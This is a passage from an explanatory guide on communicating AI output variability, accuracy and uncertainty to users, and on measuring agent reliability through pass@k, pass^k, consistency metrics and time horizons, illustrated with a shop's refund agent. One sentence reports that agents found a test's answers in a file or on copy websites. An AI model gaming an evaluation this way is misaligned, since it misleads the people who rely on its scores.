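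Swoopes and colleagues took their highlighting from *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024), which reports that such features helped participants manage some comparisons they had previously found too difficult. The highlighting colours what the replies have in common, which suits someone looking for patterns. RELIC suits fact-checking better. It splits a reply into claims and uses another language model to compare each one with a set of further replies. A blue bar beside a key word shows how many of those replies support it, and an orange bar shows how many contradict it. Users can click a bar to read the corresponding sentences.

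Ten people tested RELIC by correcting a short biography of Don Featherstone, who designed the pink plastic flamingo. They found the tool easy to use, but the test had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they corrected more mistakes than they would have without it. They read the bars in different ways. Some deleted any claim that was missing from most of the other replies, while one kept minor details unless another reply contradicted them. Where the replies disagreed, several made the details vaguer, for example by changing "2007" to "2000s", which is often sensible. One participant enjoyed editing the text until the orange bars turned blue. This is riskier, because it makes the text match the model's other replies, which may also be wrong.

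With 20 or more outputs, even a well-marked list takes a long time to read. Reif and colleagues built GROVE, a tool that merges the outputs into a single diagram, in which shared wording forms one path that branches where the outputs differ. They compared it with a plain list in three experiments, using descriptions of monsters and places for a fantasy game. People were 12 percentage points more accurate with the diagram at judging which of two sets was more varied. With the list, they were 6 points more accurate on questions about the contents of one set and 10 points more accurate at finding specific differences between two. A diagram is therefore good for showing a developer how much a system varies, but a list is better for the manager, who needs to know which detail is in dispute.

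### Showing an agreement score

An agreement score replaces the extra replies with a number, such as the share that gave the same answer. The score is quick to read, but users may take a label like "70% confident" as the chance that the answer is right. "7 of 10 replies said six years" is harder to misread and shows that the sample is small. If seven of ten replies agree, the 95% Wilson interval for the share that would agree in the long run is 40% to 89%, so a difference between six and eight matching replies means little.

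The score should link to the replies it is based on. One of RELIC's users said that the number of supporting replies "only makes sense when I can check the corresponding sentences". The minority answer should be visible without a click, since the Nobel experiment suggests that people who see a majority may not look further. In the logic puzzle, a score based on the opening sentences would have shown 80% agreement on the wrong person. If the software had also shown the minority answer, "Clarissa", a user could have checked both answers against the puzzle.

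### When each run of an agent is long and costly

None of these experiments involved an agent that carries out tasks. Reif and colleagues leave displaying tool calls to future research, and Kim and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to automated tasks. The following suggestions are therefore based on costs and on how agents work.

A second reply from a chatbot costs very little, but a second run of an agent may take an hour, and its actions may be hard to undo. Suppose the shop can run the refund agent on a copy of its records for 20p a time, and a clerk can check a refund for £1 and catches every mistake. Two extra runs per refund cost 40p. If the three runs disagree on one refund in ten, and the clerk checks only those, the total is 50p per refund, half the cost of checking them all. But the shop will still pay out on any mistake that all three runs make. If a run costs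 50p or more, the extra runs cost at least as much as the clerk, so the shop should have her check every refund instead.

Repeating only the decision often takes less computation than repeating the whole run. Before the agent pays anything, the software could ask the model several times whether to pay, refuse or escalate, and send the case to the clerk if the answers differ. She would need only the proposed action, the amount and the reason for each choice, because complete logs of several runs would take longer to read than the order itself.

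The software has to repeat enough of the run to include the likely cause of a mistake. If the agent refused the kettle refund because its search had returned the paragraph on sale items, five decisions based on that paragraph might all be refusals, and the clerk would see perfect agreement on the wrong answer. Repeating the search as well would give the agent a chance to find the right paragraph, and would still take much less computation than five complete runs.

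## Telling users about accuracy, uncertainty and limits

Several outputs can show a user how much an answer varies, but not how often the system is right. The people who run the system may know its accuracy from tests. Suppose a shop has tested its refund agent once on each of 200 past requests, and the agent handled 190 correctly. A new clerk would need weeks to see that many cases herself. But she will also see the agent succeed or fail as she works, and those cases may influence her more than the test result does.

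### A stated figure and the user's own experience

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) describes an experiment with 1,994 American online workers. Participants read about people at real speed-dating events and predicted whether each would want to see their date again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Some read that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases, while others got no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions. After 20 cases, a screen showed participants their own accuracy and the model's, which was 80% for everyone.

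Before they saw the screen of results, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than the rest. Figures of 60% and 70% had about the same effect as no figure. The stated accuracy lost most of its influence after that one screen, explaining 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched before it and 1.4% afterwards.

That was probably an overreaction, at least among people who had read the higher figures. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time, so the results hardly contradicted the claim. But a test may not resemble real use, so there is good reason to give some weight to experience.

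In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 cases right. After a perfect score, people who had read a stated accuracy of 90% still switched more than those who had read 60%. After a score of 55%, there was no clear difference between the two groups. Ignoring the 90% claim after that score was sensible, because a model with 90% accuracy would score 55% or lower on 20 cases only about once in 17,000 tries. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, compared stated figures of 50% and 90%. With this larger gap, the stated figure still affected people after a score of 55%.

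In the first experiment, even people who had read a figure of 95% agreed with the model more often after the results screen showed that it had scored 80%. Yin and colleagues think people were comparing the model with themselves, since only 68 of the 1,994 had done at least as well as the model. They suggest asking users to try the task before seeing the model's answers. The shop could also show the clerks' own error rate beside the agent's. Without a comparison, users may take even a poor figure as a reason to rely on the AI. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) cites a study in which any stated accuracy made people rely on an AI more, even 50% on a choice between two answers.

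### Ways of expressing a success rate

The shop could present the same 200 results in several ways:

| Format | What the clerk sees |
|---|---|
| Percentage | "95% accurate" |
| Frequency | "Fails about 1 time in 20 on requests like yours" |
| Interval | "Fails on 5 requests in 100, and the true figure is probably between 3 and 9" |
| Icon array | A grid of 100 small squares, five of them red |
| Simulated experience | A quick replay of past requests, each marked right or wrong |

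A percentage is short but doesn't show what it is a percentage of. The clerk might take "95% accurate" to mean that each refund is nearly the right amount. A frequency avoids this by specifying the cases counted. In research on risk communication, frequencies have also reduced some common errors, such as forgetting how rare a disease is when interpreting a test for it.

Cao and colleagues tested frequencies with an AI system that helped members of the public screen 15 pictures of moles for skin cancer. The AI was right on 12 of them. Participants answered first and then saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a confidence score. The score was shown as a raw percentage, a percentage corrected to match the model's actual accuracy more closely, or the corrected score as a frequency. Correcting the percentage did not help significantly. The frequency helped people adjust how much they relied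 on the AI and made them less inclined to favour whatever confirmed their first answer. These scores described single answers, so the study is only indirect evidence for using frequencies to report an overall success rate.

Designers may avoid intervals for fear that admitting uncertainty will put users off. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this with news about subjects such as unemployment. A numerical range reduced people's trust in the figure only slightly, while a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. If the same holds for AI systems, the shop would lose little trust by giving the range.

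The evidence for icon arrays comes mainly from medicine. *Using icon arrays to communicate medical risks* (Galesic, Garcia-Retamero and Gigerenzer, 2009) found that these grids helped people understand how much a treatment reduces a risk, especially people who were poor with numbers. An icon array would show the clerk the 95 successes and the five failures together, which may keep her from remembering only one or the other.

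Simulated experience has helped people with harder problems. In *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes* (2011), Hogarth and Soyer gave people well-known probability puzzles and let them watch simulated outcomes one after another. Even those with little statistical training then gave accurate answers. A replay of an AI agent's past runs has to be long enough to show its failures. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time and the replay shows 20 runs chosen at random, 36% of users will see no failures. A replay of 100 runs with exactly five failures, in random order, would avoid this. The results screen in the speed-dating experiments suggests that users would find such a replay persuasive, so the shop should be wary if the vendor picked the runs.

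### Confidence in a single answer

A success rate is the same for every request, while a confidence score can warn the clerk about a particular one. To check such scores, researchers sort answers into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share of its answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap:

Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

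where n_b is the number of answers in group *b* and n is the total. If the agent reports 90% confidence on 100 refunds and gets 75 right, the gap for that group is 0.15. Cao and colleagues reduced their model's error from 0.11 to 0.06 with a standard correction. They measured it on 50 pictures in ten groups, or about five pictures per group, so both figures are rough. A shop with 200 test requests should use only three or four groups.

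A confidence score can also be accurate without helping the user find mistakes. If the agent reports 95% confidence on every refund and is right 95% of the time, its calibration error is zero, but the clerk can't tell which refunds to check. Suppose it instead reports 99% on 80 of every 100 refunds and 79% on the other 20, and both figures are accurate. It still makes five mistakes per 100 refunds on average, but 4.2 of them are among the 20 with the lower score. By checking those 20, the clerk would catch 84% of the mistakes.

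People don't always act on confidence scores. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task with a model that gave a confidence score for each prediction. They varied how high the scores were and the model's stated and observed accuracy. Higher scores made people believe more strongly that a prediction was right, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed it. Stated and observed accuracy affected both their belief and whether they followed the prediction. The study mainly compared models with generally high or low scores, so it doesn't show how well users can pick out one model's doubtful answers.

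Words may influence users more than scores do. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, most of them with a fictional AI's help. When the AI's answers began with first-person phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

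People interpret words such as "very likely" differently. In reports on climate change, the phrase officially means a chance of more than 90%, but Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found that many readers took it to mean much less. They recommend giving the number along with the word. The wording also has to reflect how often the system is right. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations increased people's confidence without making the answers more accurate. Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence brought people's estimates closer to its actual accuracy.

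### Introductions that describe a weakness

A designer can also describe a system's limits before anyone uses it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) gave 418 British adults one of five introductions to an AI system that looks for skin cancer in pictures of moles. One group saw no example predictions. Three groups saw two examples each, which were both confident for one group, both unconfident for another, and one of each for the third. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction a lot. Everyone then rated 15 predictions.

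People who had learned about this weakness trusted the predictions more than people who had seen no examples, with average ratings of 73 and 67 out of 100. But the two introductions also differed in their examples. Compared with people who had seen one example of each kind without the warning, the difference was only about two points and not significant. The study offers some reassurance that admitting a weakness need not reduce trust, but it doesn't show that the admission itself raised trust.

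Trust did not become better matched to the AI's performance over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which predictions were right. Ventura and colleagues also conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The cases explained about 31% of the variation in the distance between people's trust and the AI's performance, compared with 3% for the introduction. But the cases also determined how well the AI performed, so this distance would have varied between sets of cases even if everyone had always given a trust rating of 70. The cases explained only about 6% of the variation in trust itself, and the introduction explained another 5%.

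### Messages that adapt to the user's trust

An introduction comes before the user has formed an opinion of the AI. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested messages that change as the user's opinion changes. Participants worked through 30 problems. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each problem, participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and confidence score, and could then change their own. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

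When doctors disagreed with the AI, their trust in it affected whether they accepted its diagnosis. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The adaptive version explained why the AI's answer might be right when trust was below 5, and why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. Most of the experiments used a simulated AI, but one used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a majority vote over ten replies. For a user with high trust, the software also showed the reasoning behind a minority answer, if there was one. These results cover the questions on which the user and the model first disagreed:

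| Measure | No adaptation | Adaptive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers, at low or high trust | 58% | 68% |
| Correct advice rejected, at low trust | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong advice accepted, at high trust | 56% | 42% |

With the simulated AI, showing an explanation every time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. A forced ten-second pause before the final answer also reduced over-reliance among people with high trust. Showing people with low trust a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help, and the message was untrue because the software was doing no extra work.

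These results are promising but need testing on a larger scale, because each group had only 20 or 30 people. The comparison covers moments of low or high trust, and the explanations may have changed which users reached those moments. The method also depends on asking users for a trust rating after every problem. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to predict the ratings from users' activity, none of their five methods reliably identified moments of high or low trust.

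High trust isn't necessarily too high. If an agent is right 99% of the time, a clerk who rates their trust in it at 9 out of 10 doesn't need to read reasons to doubt every answer. It would be better to decide when to show such reasons based on the gap between the user's trust and the system's record.

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot built to correct users who trust it too much or too little. It estimates the user's trust, H, mostly from whether the user accepts each answer, and the system's trustworthiness, M, from notes that an observer makes during the session. Both run from 0 to 1. If H exceeds M by more than a threshold of between 0.06 and 0.08, the screen shows the warning "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." If M exceeds H by the same margin, the screen shows a message that the system generally performs well.

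Fifteen people used the chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance and law, with 144 recorded steps. When a warning appeared without any other intervention, the user's estimated trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps where trust was too high and 26 of 38 where it was too low. But it also stayed the same on 19 of 29 steps where trust was well matched and the design shows no warning, so these counts alone can't show that the warnings failed.

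Still, such warnings would probably achieve little. At the intended thresholds, 103 of the 144 steps required a warning, always with the same wording, so users had little to learn after the first. Some of the messages also had no basis. The starting value of M, 0.925, was the model's score on a general knowledge exam. All 15 users started with lower trust, so the software classed them as trusting the chatbot too little before the chatbot had answered any questions.

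Estimated trust changed more when observers added an instruction to the model, for example to correct a mistake or explain an answer. It rose on 14 of these 21 steps and fell on five. Observers chose when to add instructions, often after trust had already fallen, so Ding and colleagues don't claim that the instructions caused the changes. Still, this difference fits the results for adaptive explanations, which also gave users new information about the answer in front of them.

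### What the refund agent could show

The following messages apply these findings to the refund agent, though nobody has tested the exact wording. Suppose that the 200 test requests were 150 simple returns, of which the agent got three wrong, and 50 damage claims, of which it got seven wrong. The clerk's first screen gives the two rates separately:

> We tested this agent on 200 past requests. It was wrong on 2 in 100 simple returns and 14 in 100 damage claims. We tested few damage claims, so the true figure could be between 7 and 26 in 100. Its most common mistake is applying the 14-day limit for sale items to other goods. We have not tested it on foreign orders, so we ask that you handle those yourself.

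Two grids of 100 squares appear below the text, one with two red squares and the other with 14. The clerks' own error rates appear beside them. A button replays 100 past returns, including two failures, and the clerk can open any of them to see what went wrong.

The clerk checks her first four returns, and the agent gets the fourth one wrong. She may now be inclined to give up on it. Telling her that the agent performs well in general would not explain what she has just seen, so the screen gives her the cause and the odds:

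> The agent refused this return because it treated the kettle as a sale item. You have found 1 mistake in 4 returns. In our test, it made 3 mistakes in 150 returns. If that rate is right, about 8 in 100 new users will find a mistake in their first four returns. We ask that you keep checking the time limit on every refusal.

The shop should also decide in advance when to withdraw this reassurance. If the agent really fails on 2% of returns, only about 1.6% of clerks will find two or more mistakes in their first ten returns. A clerk who finds that many should see a message that the agent is doing worse than expected, and the manager should look into it.

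Some months later, the agent has processed 100 returns without a reported mistake. By now the clerk checks only one in five, and her approvals have become very quick. The software can use that speed as a cue without having to guess how much she trusts the agent:

> You have checked 20 of the last 100 returns and found no mistakes, but nobody has checked the other 80. At the error rate in our test, about 2 of the 100 would be wrong. Here is one of the unchecked returns, a refusal that depended on a time limit. Could you compare it with the order before you continue?

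Even if the agent is no better than the test suggested, a clerk who checks 20 returns will find no mistakes about two times in three. The message therefore gives her a real case to check, which is harder to ignore than a general warning. It should appear only occasionally, with a different case each time, or she will learn to dismiss it. The shop should also tell clerks that the timing of the message depends on how they work.

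If the provider changes the model, the screen should show a notice that these figures are for the old model, then return to the first message once the shop has results for the new one.

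## Reporting how much an agent varies from run to run

The shop's screen showed clerks how often the refund agent is right on average. Most published test results also give an average, which can hide how much an agent's results on each task vary from run to run. *SWE-agent* (2024), an early study of coding agents, ran one agent six times on the same set of software faults. The agent fixed between 17.3% and 18.7% of the faults in each run but 32.7% at least once, so it was succeeding on different faults in different runs. A programmer can't tell from an average of 18% whether it is worth running the agent again on a particular fault.

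### Two agents with the same average

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs at a task succeeds, averaged over all the tasks in a test. Pass^k is the chance that all *k* runs succeed, averaged the same way. If an agent's success rate on a task is *p*, the first chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k for that task and the second is p^k.

Two agents can both average an 80% success rate. The variable agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, while the predictable agent always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

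| Agent | One run | At least one of five (pass@5) | All five (pass^5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| Predictable | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The variable agent is better for work that someone can easily check and retry, because retrying doesn't help with the predictable agent. A programmer whose tests catch every mistake can run the variable agent until the tests pass, which takes 1.25 attempts on average.

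The predictable agent is better for unattended work, as long as the shop can find out which tasks it fails. If they are all foreign orders, a clerk can take those and leave the rest to the agent. The shop can't separate out the variable agent's failures this way, so somebody has to check everything it does. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant to a person, who can catch its mistakes, but is unacceptable on its own.

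Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task, not on k different tasks. If five customers send five different requests, chosen at random, either agent has a 33% chance of handling all five well. The agents differ only when the same task comes up repeatedly.

To estimate these measures, a tester needs several runs of each task. If *c* of *m* runs succeeded, the standard estimates for that task are

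pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *m*. With eight successes in ten runs, pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. Raising the observed rate of 0.8 to the fifth power would give 33%, but that shortcut is too generous on average. For a task with a true success rate of 50%, five runs and the shortcut would give an average estimate of 11%, when the true value is 3%. The standard formulas avoid this bias but need at least *k* runs of each task.

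### Where real agents fall between the extremes

Researchers first used pass@k to evaluate programs that write code, because software tests can identify a correct attempt. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs on τ-bench's retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only 25%. If GPT-4o had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have handled some tasks dependably and others badly.

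Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three models on 500 coding tasks, with two sets of agent software and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on each task, for a total of 60,000 runs. The table compares two of the combinations with imaginary agents that have the same average but are equally good at every task.

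| Agent | One run | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Same average on every task | 34.4% | 88% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Same average on every task | 63.5% | 99% | 10% |

In five attempts, Devstral-2 would solve about half the tasks every time, never solve a quarter of them, and have mixed results on the remaining 27%. For DeepSWE-preview, the mixed group is 37%. A user would want to know which tasks have mixed results, because one successful trial on any of them would be misleading.

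Overall scores also varied between runs, and for each of the 12 combinations, the best of ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst. One version of DeepSWE-preview scored from 28.8% to 32.4%, so a developer who published only the best run could appear to have made progress without changing anything. These scores came from 500 tasks. On a test with 20 similar tasks, chance would move the score about five times as much.

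The best run is also a poor basis for comparing agents. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, Claude Opus and Qwen had the same best score of 0.80, but Qwen reached it in only one run.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a tester typically needs to run the whole test nine times per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points between agents. Detecting a one-point difference takes 36 runs per agent. These figures cover only the variation between runs on the same 500 tasks, so they don't show whether the better agent would also score higher on other tasks.

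Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier in any of the six comparisons. It also cut DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4% with one set of agent software. Even at zero, two runs of the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one example, two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens, until the model wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. It then searched different parts of the code, and only the second run succeeded.

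### Separating reliability from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues measure their four parts of reliability with 12 metrics: four for consistency, three each for robustness and predictability, and two for safety. The consistency metrics cover whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take those actions in the same order, and cost similar amounts.

In their February 2026 preprint, they applied these metrics to 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025. Each model attempted 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, with five runs per task. Accuracy rose steadily over those 18 months. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the assistant tasks. They measured outcome consistency, the part of consistency that depends only on success or failure, at between 30% and 75%.

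That last range needs reinterpreting because the formula behind it was faulty. For each task, the researchers divided the variance of the results by p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so that a difference in success rate would not look like a difference in consistency. But when every result is either a success or a failure, the variance is always p(1 − p), so the ratio is 1 for every task with mixed results. A correction for small samples multiplied the variance by 5/4, which raised the ratio to 1.25. The score was 1 minus this ratio, so any task with mixed results scored −0.25, which the software raised to 0, while a task with five matching results scored 1. The range was in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. This is still worth knowing, but it treats four successes in five as no more consistent than three.

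Other researchers spotted the problem, and Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's live dashboard, now uses the formula given earlier, (2p − 1)². This is equivalent to dividing the variance by 1/4, the largest value it can have for any task. The new score is smoother but still depends on accuracy. Averaged over a set of tasks, it equals

(2P − 1)² + 4V

where P is the average success rate and V is the variance of the success rate between tasks. At an average of 80%, the score can be anything from 0.36, for the variable agent, to 1, for the predictable one. At 95% it can't fall below 0.81, so every very accurate agent will look consistent.

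Very weak agents can look consistent too, because they fail most of the time. The least accurate of the 15 agents on the dashboard succeeds 16.7% of the time and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while an agent that succeeds 50.3% of the time scores 0.55. This may partly explain why small models often seem at least as consistent as large ones, although Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

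Comparisons are fairer between agents with similar accuracy. One agent on the dashboard has 50.3% accuracy and a consistency score of 0.55, while another has 49.9% and 0.67. The difference in consistency supports the researchers' reply to the objection that reliability is just accuracy. They accept that a perfect agent would be perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect and that equally accurate ones can fail in different ways.

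The comparison over time is harder to interpret. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety so that averaging doesn't hide rare disasters. Among the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but the overall score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, so its trend line will almost always look flatter. The predictability score also rises with accuracy. An agent that gives the same, perfectly calibrated confidence on every task scores 0.75 if it is right half the time and 0.95 if it is right 95% of the time. The study shows that accuracy doesn't guarantee reliability, but the slower rise in reliability is partly a result of how the two are scored.

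The dashboard has added newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, though all three companies have since released others. These models were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones. They were slightly more reliable on the airline tasks, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on the assistant tasks. The researchers also found that agents could find some of the assistant test's answers in a file or on websites that host copies, and have blocked access to both.

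### Longer tasks

A test of short tasks may overstate how well an agent will do on long ones. Khanal and colleagues gave ten open models 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing, with three runs of each. The average success rate was 76% on tasks that would take a person up to five minutes, 60% on tasks of five to 30 minutes, and about 51% on longer ones.

The ranking of the models also changed. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, at 94.9%, but fell to 66.7% on tasks of two hours or more, where three other models scored about 80% or higher. When the researchers gave credit for partly finished tasks, coding scores halved between the shortest and longest tasks, while document processing scores barely changed. Some documents that would take a person an hour needed only four to eight actions from the agent, so a report should give the number of actions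 as well as the human time.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that, as tasks get longer, success falls faster than it would if every step had the same independent chance of failure, but their evidence is mixed. Qwen3 30B, the model they highlight, succeeded on only 22% of tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, when that assumption predicts 33%. However, eight of the ten models did better than the same calculation predicts. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that one success rate per step described the decline well. Both studies support reporting results separately for short and long tasks.

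Khanal and colleagues also found that the results of the four best models varied about two and a half times as much on longer tasks as on shorter ones, and they call this a sign of capability. Most of the increase follows from p(1 − p) again. MiniMax M2.5 succeeded on 93.9% of the shorter tasks and 83.2% of the longer ones. That drop alone would multiply the variance by 2.4, and the measured factor was 2.6, so a buyer would learn more from the two success rates than from the change in variance.

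### What a 27-hour time horizon means

The research group METR summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon. It records how long skilled people take to do each task, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from that time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours. An agent with that horizon fails as often as it succeeds on tasks that take skilled people 27 hours, so there is no reason to expect it to finish a particular one. The figure also doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for 27 hours.

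A stricter success threshold gives a much shorter time horizon. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The other rows in this table come from a curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through those two points.

| Required success rate | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | about 9 minutes |
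| 95% | about 4 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

The lower rows are only illustrations. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI systems as 30-minute tasks. In that range, a small change in the required success rate could change the horizon a lot. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the group doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

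GPT-5's 50% horizon is about five and a half times its 80% horizon. At the same ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of roughly five hours. The ratio differs between models, so this is a rough estimate, but "five hours at 80%" would give a manager a very different impression from "27 hours". The choice of threshold matters less for measuring the pace of progress, because METR finds similar trends at 50% and 80%.

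A 50% success rate can also describe either kind of agent. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass^6 on those tasks was therefore about a third, and its pass@6 about two-thirds.

Time horizon estimates are uncertain, especially for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added harder tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human task times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the rate of growth would hardly change.

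Ordinary work may be harder for AI than METR's test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated horizons at 80% success from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. Projections based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam derived those projections from a different index of AI capability, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But METR also warns that its tasks are tidier than most real work, because they have clear instructions and results that software can score.

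### A reliability report for the refund agent

A useful report gives the results in enough detail for readers to answer their own questions. In the earlier example, the shop tested its agent once on each of 200 past requests. Suppose the manager now picks 40 of those requests at random and runs each one four more times. She could report the results like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| System | Refund agent 2.3, vendor's model 4.1, default settings, shop instructions of 1 November |
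| Test dates | 2–13 November 2026 |
| Tasks | 200 past requests chosen at random: 150 simple returns and 50 damage claims, with no foreign orders |
| Runs | 360: one for each request, plus four more for each of 40 requests (30 returns and 10 claims). Two runs timed out and count as failures |
| Success on the first run | 95% (95% interval 91–97%). Returns 98% (94–99%), claims 86% (74–93%) |
| Successes in five runs, for the 40 repeated requests | Five: 34 requests. Four: 3. Three: 1. Two: 1. One: 0. None: 1 |
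| Right all five times (pass^5) | 34 of 40, or 85% (71–93%). Returns 28 of 30, claims 6 of 10 |
| Severity of the ten first-run failures | Six valid refunds refused, three wrong amounts (the worst overpaid by £35), one customer left without a reply |
| Cost per run | Average 20p. One run in 20 cost more than 45p, and the most expensive cost £1.10 |

The row with the number of successes in five runs is the most informative because readers can use it to calculate pass@k or pass^k for any *k* up to five. For example, pass^2 is 90.5%, which is the estimated chance that two customers with the same request would both get the right result. If the report gave only pass^k, a vendor could choose a small *k* to make the agent look better.

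The right *k* depends on how many times the agent will do the same task before anyone checks the results. If the agent also compiles a spreadsheet every weekday evening and the manager checks them on Fridays, pass^5 gives the chance that a full week of spreadsheets is correct. If a programmer has reliable software tests and is willing to run the agent three times, pass@3 is more relevant. The shop has no use for pass@5 on refunds, because the agent can't issue the same refund five times and keep the best attempt.

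The manager should start with the one request that failed all five times, since it probably has a cause she can find, such as a missing page in the policy. The five requests with mixed results are harder to fix. Three of them are damage claims, which is a good reason to have a clerk approve every claim for now.

The severity row should also list serious failures that the tester looked for but didn't find. If none of the 200 first runs changed another customer's order, the true rate of that mistake could still be as high as 1.5%. Costs need a range as well as an average, because an agent that sometimes gets stuck can use up a budget. On Princeton's dashboard, the top agent's score for steady use of resources implies that time and cost typically varied by about a fifth of their average between runs of the same task.

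A report should also count unfinished runs. In a trial for Khanal and colleagues' study, three models on free accounts ran out of their daily allowance after the short tasks but before the long ones. Leaving out the missing runs made the models look up to 15% better.

### Whether the extra runs are worth it

Repeated runs can take a lot of compute and time. The KTH study used more than 25 billion tokens, and METR needs one to two weeks for about 1,000 runs, partly because equipment breaks and people have to check for cheating. But Khanal and colleagues completed more than 23,000 runs for an estimated $80 to $120, using fairly cheap models and mostly automatic scoring.

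Repeats cost the shop little compared with the rest of the test. The first 200 runs cost £40 at 20p each, and the clerks' time to work out the correct result for every request cost another £200. The 160 extra runs cost only £32, because software can check them against the results the clerks have already worked out. A tester whose runs take hours could repeat a smaller sample two or three times. If she only wants a more precise average, she should spend the money on new tasks instead, as the intraclass correlation showed earlier.

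A more serious objection is that buyers will ignore all this and look only at the 95%. Many probably will, especially if they see the table first. The report could open with two sentences: "The agent was right on 95% of requests at the first attempt. When we repeated 40 requests, it was right all five times on 34 of them." The table can follow for readers who need more detail.

These details can also influence decisions even if some buyers never study them. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before they let an agent work unsupervised, much as regulators certify aircraft. The shop's owner could require a pass^5 of at least 90% for each type of request. The manager would then have to report it and test enough tasks to show that the agent meets the standard. The result of 28 out of 30 for simple returns is above 90%, but its interval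 runs from 79% to 98%, so she should repeat more of the returns before she switches off the checks.

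## Measuring whether users' trust matches reliability

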